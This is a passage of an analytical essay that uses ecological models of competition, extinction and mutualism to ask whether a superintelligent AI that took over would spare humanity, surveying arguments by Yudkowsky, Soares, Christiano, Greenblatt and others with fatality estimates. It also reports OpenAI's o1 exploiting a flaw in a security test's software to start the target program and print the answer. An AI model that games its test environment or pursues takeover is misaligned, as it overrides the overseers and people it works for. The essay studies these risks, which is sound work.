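The model shows that a cultural advantage would have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals, but it doesn't establish that they had one. Some archaeologists see no substantial difference in technology between the two groups. The competition in the equations could also include violence. In Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), Feldman said there was presumably a lot of violence, since a hand axe can be a weapon as well as a tool.

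*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) adds geography. In its model, modern humans can advance in two waves. In the first, a sparse population with few skilled people lives alongside the Neanderthals. In the second, a denser and more skilled population may replace them. This could explain why archaeologists find a patchy set of modern tools before a more widespread one.

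When modern humans enter land that Neanderthals already hold, the minimum speed of their front is

v = 2√(rD(1 − αK₁/K₂)),

where K₁ and K₂ are the Neanderthal and modern carrying capacities and α is the effect of Neanderthals on modern humans. This is the formula for grey squirrels with an extra term for the residents' resistance. With equal carrying capacities and an α of 0.5, resistance slows the front by only 29%. The archaeological estimates are consistent with this. Modern humans advanced by about 0.4 to 0.5 kilometres a year through Neanderthal territory, against 0.4 to 1.1 when hunters resettled northern Europe after the last ice age.

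### Replacement without any advantage

Modern humans may not have needed better culture to replace Neanderthals, either. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) modeled Europe as a fixed number of territories, each holding one band. At every step, a random band dies out and is replaced by a copy of another band, chosen without regard to species. Occasionally a band arrives from Africa, with the same chance as any other of filling the vacancy.

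Suppose there are 100 territories and a band arrives every ten steps on average. Each arrival has about a 1% chance of gaining a territory. If it does, its descendants have about a 1% chance of eventually filling Europe, so roughly one arrival in 10,000 succeeds. The wait for a successful arrival is about 100,000 steps, during which each territory changes hands about 1,000 times.

The takeover itself is much quicker. Each territory changes hands about 100 times, which takes 10,000 years at one change per century. This is close to the 12,000 years of overlap that Kolodny and Feldman take from the archaeological record. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, their statistical test rejects the model only if territories changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

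In this model, modern humans replace Neanderthals because new bands can arrive from Africa if the last one in Europe dies out, while Neanderthals have no outside population to replace their last band. Even when Neanderthals can also migrate to Africa, modern humans are more likely to prevail because the African population is larger. The archaeological record may look like a steady advance by a superior species only because we're looking at an attempt that succeeded.

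The two sides still compete, since one band's territory is unavailable to another, but neither is better at competing. The result weakens the argument from abundance, because a large AI population in space could keep sending machines to Earth after every failure. People have no second population elsewhere from which to resettle Earth.

### Climate, interbreeding and small numbers

Climate swings affected Neanderthals. In a University of Cologne model of Spain and Portugal, reported by Archaeology Magazine, they were highly sensitive to alternating cold and warm periods, and in most runs they never met modern humans. But Neanderthals had recovered from earlier cold periods, and in Germany their population may have peaked just before modern humans arrived.

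Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes simulations from South Korea's Institute for Basic Science in which only competition, not abrupt climate changes or interbreeding, could account for how quickly Neanderthals disappeared. That result is only as reliable as the researchers' assumption about competitive advantage.

Most people today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so modern humans and Neanderthals must have interbred. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) proposes that repeated small arrivals of modern humans gradually absorbed the Neanderthals. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) found no recent modern human ancestry in 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France, even though modern humans had already reached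 the region. This makes absorption less likely in that region but doesn't rule it out, because children of mixed parentage might have grown up in modern human groups.

The same genomes are evidence against inbreeding as the main cause. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argued that small numbers alone might have driven the Neanderthals extinct through inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects, in which a small population grows more slowly because, for example, mates are hard to find. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations over time, and no sign of the mating between close relatives that earlier researchers had found in Siberian Neanderthals. Bad luck and Allee effects could still have mattered.

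| Explanation | What it explains well | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural competition | How a small group displaced a larger one, and why there may have been two waves | Archaeologists dispute the cultural advantage |
| Neutral replacement | A long overlap that ended in favour of the side with more migrants | Territories must have changed hands fairly often |
| Climate | Local declines | Neanderthals had survived earlier swings |
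| Interbreeding | Neanderthal DNA in people today | Late Neanderthals in Belgium and France had no recent modern ancestry |
| Small numbers | Why a modest setback could be fatal | Neanderthals had lived in small populations for a very long time |

These explanations can be combined, and competition probably played some part, but lack of land did not. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000. Even with 70,000 Neanderthals, an area the size of Europe would have had more than 100 square kilometres for each of them.

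Some Neanderthals found a refuge that gave them a few thousand more years. They survived until perhaps 36,000 years ago in southern Iberia, which modern humans had not yet colonised, according to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*.

### What people did to large animals

Modern humans settled every continent except Antarctica. Many large mammals died out on most of them, though not always soon after people arrived. The table gives approximate dates and the share of large-mammal genera (over 44 kilograms) that died out, based on a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky.

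| Region | Arrival of modern humans | Main losses | Share of genera lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Evolved there | Spread over a long period | About a fifth |
| Northern Eurasia | About 50,000 years ago | 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | About a third |
| Australia | 65,000 to 50,000 years ago | By about 40,000 years ago | Nearly nine-tenths |
| North America | At least 16,000 years ago | 13,000 to 11,000 years ago | About seven-tenths |
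| South America | At least 14,500 years ago | 13,000 to 11,000 years ago | About four-fifths |

The climate was also changing in the Americas when the animals disappeared, but they had survived similar changes before. In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared the losses across the world. They found that the history of human settlement was a good predictor of how severe the losses were, while climate had at most a weak effect, and only in Eurasia.

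Islands provide the best evidence that people caused the extinctions. Ground sloths in the Caribbean outlived those on the American mainland by about 6,000 years and disappeared around the time people reached the islands. A change in the global climate would probably have killed the island sloths much sooner.

A small number of people can wipe out a group of animals across a large area. New Zealand's moa, flightless birds weighing up to about 200 kilograms, died out within two centuries of human settlement. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the country then had no more than about 2,500 people, or one for every 100 square kilometres. Most of the land was still unused, but hunters could cross it on foot to reach the moa.

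Large animals were vulnerable mainly because they bred slowly. A species whose numbers can grow by at most 5% a year dies out if hunters keep killing more than 5% of it each year, however much food it has.

### Did the land and sea people left alone protect other species?

People and their domestic mammals now make up nearly all the mammal mass on land. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with 390 million for people and 630 million for domestic mammals. In a later study, they estimated that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and domestic mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the human and domestic total has grown more than fivefold.

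Farming enabled the planet to support far more mammals than before, but wild mammals declined. This resembles the examples in which population 2's carrying capacity rises and population 1 shrinks.

However, people have taken less than half of the planet's plant growth. Ecologists start from the growth that would occur without people and estimate the share that people harvest, burn or prevent by changing the land. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues put that share at 13% in 1910 and 25% in 2005. That left about three-quarters for other species in 2005, though much of it was wood or grew where few large animals could live. A dominant species can evidently leave most of a resource unused and still reduce other species to a fraction of their former numbers.

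A region where people do not live can protect the animals there, but new technology can end that protection. By 2015, scientists had recorded only about 15 extinctions of marine animal species, compared with more than 500 on land. Yet Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 to about 360 by 1973, according to a 2004 estimate by Trevor Branch and colleagues. Sailing ships had been too slow to catch them, but steam power and explosive harpoons removed that protection within a few decades.

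Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, had an even shorter reprieve. When shipwrecked sailors found it in 1741, it survived only in the waters around two uninhabited islands between Russia and Alaska. Hunters had killed the last ones by about 1768.

### Which species survived, and why

Many animals have survived where people have little use for the land. In 2004, Andrea Laliberte and William Ripple compared the past and present ranges of 43 North American carnivores and hoofed mammals, and found that the species were more likely to persist where people had less influence. Rob Channell and Mark Lomolino studied 245 declining species worldwide in 2000. They found that more than a third survived only near the edges of their former range, while about 2% survived only in its centre. The survivors were often in the places people had reached last, rather than the places that had suited the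 species best.

If AI took the sunniest land, as Bardi expects, people would likewise be left with the places it wanted least.

Africa kept most of its large mammals. One common explanation is that they evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them while humans were still poor hunters. kpurens, in *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, sees this as a hopeful sign that people and AI could adapt to each other. But people may have only a few decades to adapt, while African animals had hundreds of thousands of generations. Diseases such as sleeping sickness also kept farmers and their cattle out of parts of Africa, so some of the animals may have survived because they had a refuge from people.

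Legal protection has brought some species back from very low numbers. After whalers stopped killing Antarctic blue whales, the population grew by about 7% a year. Southern white rhinos increased from fewer than 100 around 1900 to more than 15,000. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2021 that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993.

These animals passed the test of recovering from rarity, but only because people had reduced the pressure on them. By contrast, war and poaching wiped out the northern white rhino in the wild, and only two females are left in captivity. An AI could decide to let people recover, as people did with the animals that recovered, but people would then depend on it to stick to that decision.

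Other species have survived because people found them useful. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, although their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. But people have bred cattle to be docile, and they decide how many to raise and when to kill them. Even if an AI valued people, which is uncertain, the human population might recover without people regaining control of their lives.

### How AI would differ from earlier newcomers

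The comparison with these cases is too pessimistic in two respects. Hunting probably caused most of the early losses of large animals, and an AI would have no reason to eat people. Unlike the moa, people are also building the newcomer themselves and can still pass laws about it.

Habitat loss is a better analogy for how AI could affect humans. Farmers have cleared forests without hostility towards the animals in them, and an indifferent AI could cover farmland with solar panels in the same way. It might go further than farmers, because machines don't need the rain, living soil and mild climate that farming depends on.

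Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes a more hopeful comparison with bacteria, which kept many of their old niches when animals and plants evolved and opened up new ones. The essay raises the hope that people might similarly persuade machines to mine the outer planets and leave Earth alone. But bacteria can double within hours and live on what larger organisms leave behind, including their bodies. People breed slowly and need large areas of farmland, so they have more in common with the large mammals that disappeared.

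Northern mammals had plenty of room on their own continent, and modern humans had plenty in Africa, but both still moved into land that others already occupied. The comparison is imperfect because South America and Europe were good places for the newcomers to live, whereas space may offer AI far more than Earth can.

Early humans moved into worse places before the best land was full. Hunters were living in Arctic Siberia more than 30,000 years ago, when the whole world probably held no more than a few million people. Each group went where it could make a living, without considering the better land that was empty thousands of kilometres away. A single well-informed AI might make a better choice, but separate AIs competing for the nearest resources could spread much as those hunters did.

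## What would it cost AI to spare the Earth?

An AI that already ran on most of the Sun's light would give up very little by sparing the Earth. Many people take this as a reason to expect that it would. The strength of that reason depends on what the AI would lose and what would make it accept the loss.

### The price in sunlight

The Sun shines about equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance, d, its light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. The share it intercepts is

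πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)².

With R = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

The gap in a Dyson swarm would have to be larger than this suggests, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. Suppose the swarm were a single layer of collectors halfway between the Sun and Earth. For Earth to receive light from the whole Sun, the gap would need a radius of about 350,000 kilometres and would take up five or six millionths of the layer's area. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss Earth, though, and a second layer farther out could catch it.

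The gap would also have to follow Earth around its orbit. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that this takes effort, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does.

The swarm's waste heat would also be a problem. If the swarm radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. With a gap that let sunlight through, Earth would get both, which would more than double the heat it absorbs and warm it by tens of degrees. So the builder would have to aim the swarm's heat away from Earth as well as leave a gap. This looks like a small amount of extra work for anyone who can build a Dyson swarm, but they would have to do it deliberately.

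### The billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of a billionaire's fortune. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He put the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, at $170 billion, which makes the equivalent share $77.18. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault wouldn't send you $77.18 just because he could easily afford it, and a superintelligence likewise wouldn't spare Earth just because it needs so little of the Sun's light.

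Yudkowsky was arguing against the specific claim that the size of the solar system makes superintelligence safe even if nobody manages to give it good goals. An AI that left a gap for Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted to do, so it would close the gap if it had no interest in anything on Earth. Arnault, with $170 billion, could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky argues that whether he would do so depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on his wealth.

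Arnault does give money to charity, and Yudkowsky does not deny it. But if Arnault gave away $77 at a time, at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more than 2.2 billion possible uses for $77.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people would be asking to keep something they already have, and most billionaires would not rob a stranger of $77. But billionaires hold back because of the law, their reputation or their conscience. An indifferent AI would have no conscience about people, and a powerful enough one might have little to fear from their laws or their opinion of it.

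The argument also assumes that some AI wants all the sunlight. An AI content with a few gigawatts would leave nearly all of it alone. Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. AI companies want systems that can solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence.

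His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's own software, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer.

This shows persistence at a task, not an unlimited appetite for resources, just as a student who finds a clever way through an exam still stops when it is over. Yudkowsky argues, more technically, that if training leaves an AI with a hundred goals, one open-ended goal is enough to give it a use for more energy indefinitely. A lazy AI might also build an industrious one to do its work. And if many AIs exist, a single expansive one is enough to fill the available space, unless the others stop it.

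### Harvesting both the Sun and the biosphere

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and life on Earth, so it would not have to choose between them. An indifferent AI would burn the biosphere if doing so yielded more energy than collecting it used.

Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release around 2 × 10²² joules. This is more than 30 years of humanity's present energy use, so it could tempt an AI whose industry was still confined to Earth. But the Sun emits as much in about 60 microseconds, so an AI with a Dyson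 swarm would lose almost nothing by not burning the biosphere for fuel.

In addition to his point about energy, Soares argued that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival to the first. He thought it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them forever.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI since the 2000s, disagreed in the comments. He argued that providing several superintelligent guards for every person would not take many more resources than keeping the people alive. Human bodies need so little energy that even guards using a hundred times as much would need only a trivial amount. Shulman's argument works for an AI that already has vast resources. An AI that had only just taken over might not be able to guard eight billion people reliably, and might find it safer to kill them.

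### Christiano's reply

The most influential reply to Soares came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought Soares had explained badly why it was that high, and he wanted an explanation with numbers.

Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he thought keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He considered a climate ruined by rapid industry more important and more plausible than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun. He thought the energy in the biosphere was negligible in comparison. He also thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance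 of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources.

With so little at stake, even a slight preference about whether people lived or died would decide whether the AI spared or killed them. Christiano therefore thought Soares should have discussed whether an AI would care a little about people, instead of how much energy it could gain.

He thought it fairly likely that an AI would. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would pay far more than that for many causes, such as helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. AIs' preferences are probably messy too. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

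An AI that delays loses resources because the expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A month's delay would therefore lose an AI about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could ever reach, which is within Christiano's range.

Binder's growth rates and Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury swarm suggest that an AI that limited its industry on Earth might have to wait years, rather than a month, for its industry in space to catch up. But even with a ten-year delay, it would lose only two billionths of the resources it could otherwise reach. The reachable universe contains perhaps 20 billion galaxies, so an AI that could collect all their stars would lose far less by giving people the entire Sun forever than by waiting a month.

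Shulman agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". He added that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that predicting near-certain death is misleading if AI researchers should not expect it, just as it would be misleading for climate activists to say that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone.

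Soares answered that most of this was off topic, because his post was about what an indifferent AI would do, not whether an AI would be indifferent. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build a version it liked better, which he counted as killing the originals. He did not claim to be highly confident that humanity would have no future, even in some small corner of the universe.

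So they disagree less about how much an AI would give up to spare the Earth than about how often AIs will care in a way that keeps actual people alive. One commenter suggested that today's language models are evidence of such care, because companies train them to behave considerately and they seem to understand human values well. Soares replied that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. These models' behaviour is some evidence against complete indifference, but nobody has seen what one would do if it could gain a galaxy by ignoring people.

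### From cheap to spared

A patient AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them, because even a tiny share of its resources could be a vast amount. If a month's delay meant losing a third of a galaxy, the AI would lose some 30 billion stars.

Let W be the AI's total resources, c the amount it would give up to spare Earth, and v the value it places on people's survival. Suppose that each extra unit of resources is worth one unit of value to it, however many it already has. It then spares Earth if

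v > c.

An AI like this would spare the Earth only if it valued human survival more than whatever it could do with those 30 billion stars. Its total wealth, W, does not affect this comparison, whether it controls one galaxy or 20 billion.

Wealth matters if extra resources are worth less to the AI the more it already has. Suppose its satisfaction from resources grows with ln W, as economists often assume for people and money. Giving up a small amount c then costs it about c/W, so it spares Earth if

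v > c/W.

If this AI becomes a million times richer, a millionth as much concern is enough. But if it has no concern at all (v is zero), neither condition can hold, however large W becomes.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued, much like Christiano, that an extremely small amount of motivation could be enough to keep people alive. A reader objected that someone who valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would just eat peaches, rather than spend 1% of the time eating apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, even after learning that one was extremely rich. He said that people have scruples of this kind, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

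An AI could have such scruples, but they are more specific than a slight preference for a world with people in it. Yudkowsky's point about open-ended goals also matters here, because if even one of an AI's many goals gains steadily from extra resources, then beyond some level of resources the AI's loss from sparing Earth stops shrinking, no matter how quickly its other goals stop benefiting from more.

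With an otherwise empty galaxy to use, an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, so even a slight preference against people could lead it not to. Christiano's examples include an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre and one that doesn't like humans very much.

An impatient AI can also lose more by sparing the Earth. If an AI valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.9% of what it hoped to gain. That is roughly 500 million times the loss for an AI that cares only about losing galaxies.

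### When several AIs are racing

The case considered so far is an AI with no rivals. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. When AIs compete, a few days' delay can greatly change how much each one gets, even though it barely changes the total they can eventually share.

Suppose two AIs start at the same size and double every D months, and one of them stops growing for T months to protect people. When it starts again, its rival is 2^(T/D) times as large. If both then grow at the same rate until they have filled all the available space, the one that paused ends up with a share of

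1/(1 + 2^(T/D)).

| Delay | Final share if both double every year | Final share if both double every month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One week | 49.7% | 46% |
| One month | 48.6% | 33% |
| One year | 33% | 0.02% |
| Three years | 11% | Almost nothing |

With yearly doubling, the AI that spares the Earth loses 1.4% of everything the two AIs will ever control if this delays it by a month. That is nearly a billion times what an AI without a rival would lose from the same delay. The table also assumes that the larger AI never attacks the smaller one. If it did, the smaller AI could lose everything after a delay of only a week.

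An AI that spared the Earth might not save anyone, because a rival AI could use the planet instead. The hunters who killed the last Steller's sea cows were in a similar position. Humanity would have lost almost nothing by sparing the animals, but a crew that spared them went without the meat, and the next crew to land could kill them anyway.

If all the AIs agreed to pause for the same length of time, their shares would not change, and together they would lose only as much as a lone AI would by pausing. Greenblatt therefore treats an industrial race as a danger mainly if the AIs cannot coordinate. But as one commenter on Soares's post pointed out, AIs that coordinate well could also divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. At least one of them would have to want people spared. It might then persuade the others by offering little in return, since each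 would lose so little from a shared delay.

Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Once secure, the winner would lose little by sparing people. Until then, however, any AI that hoped to win would have strong reason to hurry, and people could die during the race.

### What slight concern would buy

Yudkowsky and Soares published answers to objections online to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of these, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI might spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It then describes ways this could go badly. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens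 of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

It argues more generally that an AI's other preferences would distort its concern for people. Conservationists want to preserve nature, but many would gladly remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them.

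Yudkowsky and Soares present these cases as illustrations, not predictions, and we can't infer from a list of bad outcomes how likely they are. An AI that understood people well would know that they object to being edited, and respecting such objections might be one of the simpler forms of concern. Still, the cases show that an AI could care about people without wanting to leave them alone.

Greenblatt points out that an AI only slightly motivated to preserve humans could keep them alive in shelters while boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere. He estimates that moving everyone into shelters would delay the AI by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and growing in space instead might delay it by up to three years, though probably by less than one. He thinks scanning people's brains and running them as software would demand even less of the AI,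 perhaps around a trillionth of its resources.

If the AI tried to satisfy its concern with as few resources as possible, it would therefore probably not leave Earth alone. People in shelters would survive only as long as the AI maintained them, and their numbers could recover from a disaster only if the AI made room for them. This would not be stable coexistence in the ecological sense.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues more optimistically that a superintelligence will need few of its resources to ensure humanity's survival, even if people never regain control. But this argument also depends on AIs being aligned well enough not to allow extinction.

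### Estimates of how many people would die

Participants in this debate agree that a secure and patient AI could spare people while giving up little, but their estimates of how many people would die differ widely.

Greenblatt's best guess in 2025 was that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He thought it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70% chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. He attributed most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion (15%), and smaller amounts to killing during the takeover and to AIs that actively wanted people dead.

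He has revised his estimates in both directions. In the discussion of Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. After publishing his own estimates, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to about 35%.

He guessed that around 60% of the case for AI having a small motive to spare humans came from trade with other beings, such as aliens who might reward an AI for having kept humans alive, and 40% from the AI's own concern for humans. Anyone who finds such trades far-fetched should expect more deaths than he does.

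John Clark Levin (2026) expects the outcome to be closer to all or nothing. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

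Levin doubts that billions would die as a side effect of industry while everyone else survived. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. Societies can withstand a great deal until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board. He also thinks that many analyses overestimate how rational an AI would be, since today's models often defy people because they have lapsed into something like a delusion or a malicious character.

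Levin's argument about resistance is strongest for an AI that people could still hurt. An AI strong enough to disarm everyone without killing them would not need to exterminate them. Christiano's claim that an AI would give up little by sparing people is also most realistic for an AI that strong.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but they say the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not express complete certainty. In the accompanying *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

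## Do dependence, trade and agreements change the outcome?

The main objection to the ecological approach is that competition equations describe populations that cannot plan, bargain or restrain themselves. Gause's *Paramecium* could not foresee a shortage of bacteria, agree to share them or decide to eat less, but a superintelligence might do the equivalent of any of these.

The objection is right that the equations treat a competition coefficient as fixed, while a planner could choose its own. An AI that built nothing on farmland and kept its waste heat away from Earth could bring its coefficient against people close to zero. People could then recover from a disaster however large the AI's industry became. We can still use ecology to work out how low the coefficient has to be, but whether an AI would keep it there depends on what the AI gains or loses by doing so.

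Planning can also make a competitor more dangerous. *Civil Wars* (Affili, Dipierro and colleagues, 2020) changes the Lotka–Volterra equations so that one population chooses how aggressively to attack the other. If both populations are equally suited to their surroundings, an attacker that can eliminate the other can do so with a constant level of aggression. If they are not, the attacker may have to change that level once. From some starting points, however, no strategy eliminates the other population.

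This is partly because attacking uses up the attacker's forces. If neither side can replace its losses and the attackers lose one unit for every two they destroy, 10 attackers can destroy at most 20. Reinforcements would raise that limit, so an AI with a large industry in space might win a war on Earth that the machines already here would lose.

### Partners that stop needing each other

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism when both species do better together than apart.

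In the competition equations, mutualism has negative coefficients, because each unit of one population adds room for the other. If both carrying capacities are 100 and both coefficients are −0.5, each population settles at 200, twice what it could reach alone. If the second population's carrying capacity then rises to 250, the first grows to 300. So as long as an AI industry does people more good than harm, its growth in space could benefit them.

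The benefit lasts only while the coefficient is negative. At +0.5, an AI industry with a carrying capacity of 250 eliminates people.

Plants show how abundance can weaken a partnership. Clover and soybeans feed sugar to bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria supply nitrogen in return. Toby Kiers and colleagues found in 2003 that soybeans roughly halve the reproduction of bacteria that supply no nitrogen. In 2015, Dylan Weese and colleagues tested bacteria from plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years. Clover grown with these bacteria produced 17% to 30% less plant matter than clover grown with bacteria from unfertilised plots, probably because plants with plenty of nitrogen had less need of helpful bacteria.

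Some partnerships end completely. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells. It lost them after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Tractors and cars replaced working horses and mules in America, and their numbers fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horse numbers later rose again because people enjoyed keeping them, which is a form of care rather than dependence.

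AI companies still depend on people for chips, power stations and repairs, but an industry that could use resources in space without human help would not.

### Would AI evolve to help people?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's idea with a model of natural selection. The model treats each fixed amount of computing power as one AI instance. An "aligned" instance uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, while a "self-directed" one uses all of them to make more instances.

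Alignment seems bound to die out in such a model because it slows copying. Aligned AIs may make the human population healthier and able to support more AI, but AIs that contributed nothing share that benefit.

Shared failures can favor AI systems that help people. Instances of one model run on the same software and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. If people mainly restore the instances that have helped them, alignment protects a model family from losing most of its instances for good. A family that never helps people may grow faster for years and then lose almost everything in one failure.

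When people reward AI only by restoring it after failures, selection favours this aligned share:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1).

- p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment.
- c is the fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up.
- s is how accurately people direct their help. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
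- a is the AI's capacity to restore itself, and h is the capacity that people add for each instance they help.

The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts what the AI can do for itself. If the result is negative, selection favours no alignment at all.

Some alignment may still be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao therefore calculate a required share,

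f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ)/(β₊ + β₋).

Here β₊ is the benefit to human population growth from aligned activity, β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity, γ is the human growth rate without AI, and Λ is the greatest weight that AI activity can have. At the required share, the benefit and people's own growth just offset the harm when AI vastly outnumbers people. If aligned activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and the weight of AI activity has no upper limit, a third of AI activity has to be aligned.

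In one simulation, the required share is 32%, the chance of a shared failure is 10% per cycle, alignment uses 20% of an instance's resources, and people direct their help with 98% accuracy. With these figures, the aligned share depends on how much people's help adds to the AI's own capacity for repair.

| Human repair capacity compared with AI's own | Aligned share that selection favours | Enough for people? |
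|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 43% | Yes |
| 10 times | 39% | Yes |
| 4 times | 25% | No |
| Equal | 0% | No |

People's capacity must be about six times the AI's for the aligned share to reach 32%. At two to six times, selection favours some helpful behaviour, but people still die out eventually if AI can outgrow them without their help.

### AI that can repair itself

Dependence changes the outcome if AI needs people to recover from any shared failure. As people become scarce, each failure destroys more of the AI population. Its harmful influence then shrinks, and people recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such an AI cannot drive the human population to zero, even when it behaves too badly for people to prosper alongside it. In one simulation, the human population declines, the AI population collapses, and then both grow again.

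This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the equations allow a population to fall to any positive number, whereas a real population of a few thousand could die out by bad luck. People who survived only because the machines kept breaking down might also go through repeated collapses.

An AI that can repair itself doesn't face that limit. If it can also outgrow people without their help, the outcome depends on whether alignment spreads widely enough before the human population declines too far. Alignment becomes more valuable to AI as the population grows, because people can offer more help, and less valuable as it shrinks. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures, and alignment reached the required share within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one successful run, five failures in the first human generation slowed the AI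 enough for alignment to reach that share. In a run with only one failure, the human population declined towards zero.

Plentiful space would tend to weaken this protection. Suppose people can repair a fixed number of machines, and their repair capacity per machine starts at 20 times the AI's own. If the AI population quadruples, the ratio falls to five, which is already too low. After an elevenfold increase, selection favours no alignment at all, although neither the AI's technology nor people's behaviour has changed. People could not send repair crews to billions of machines in the asteroid belt, but a software patch would avoid this limit because it can serve any number of machines.

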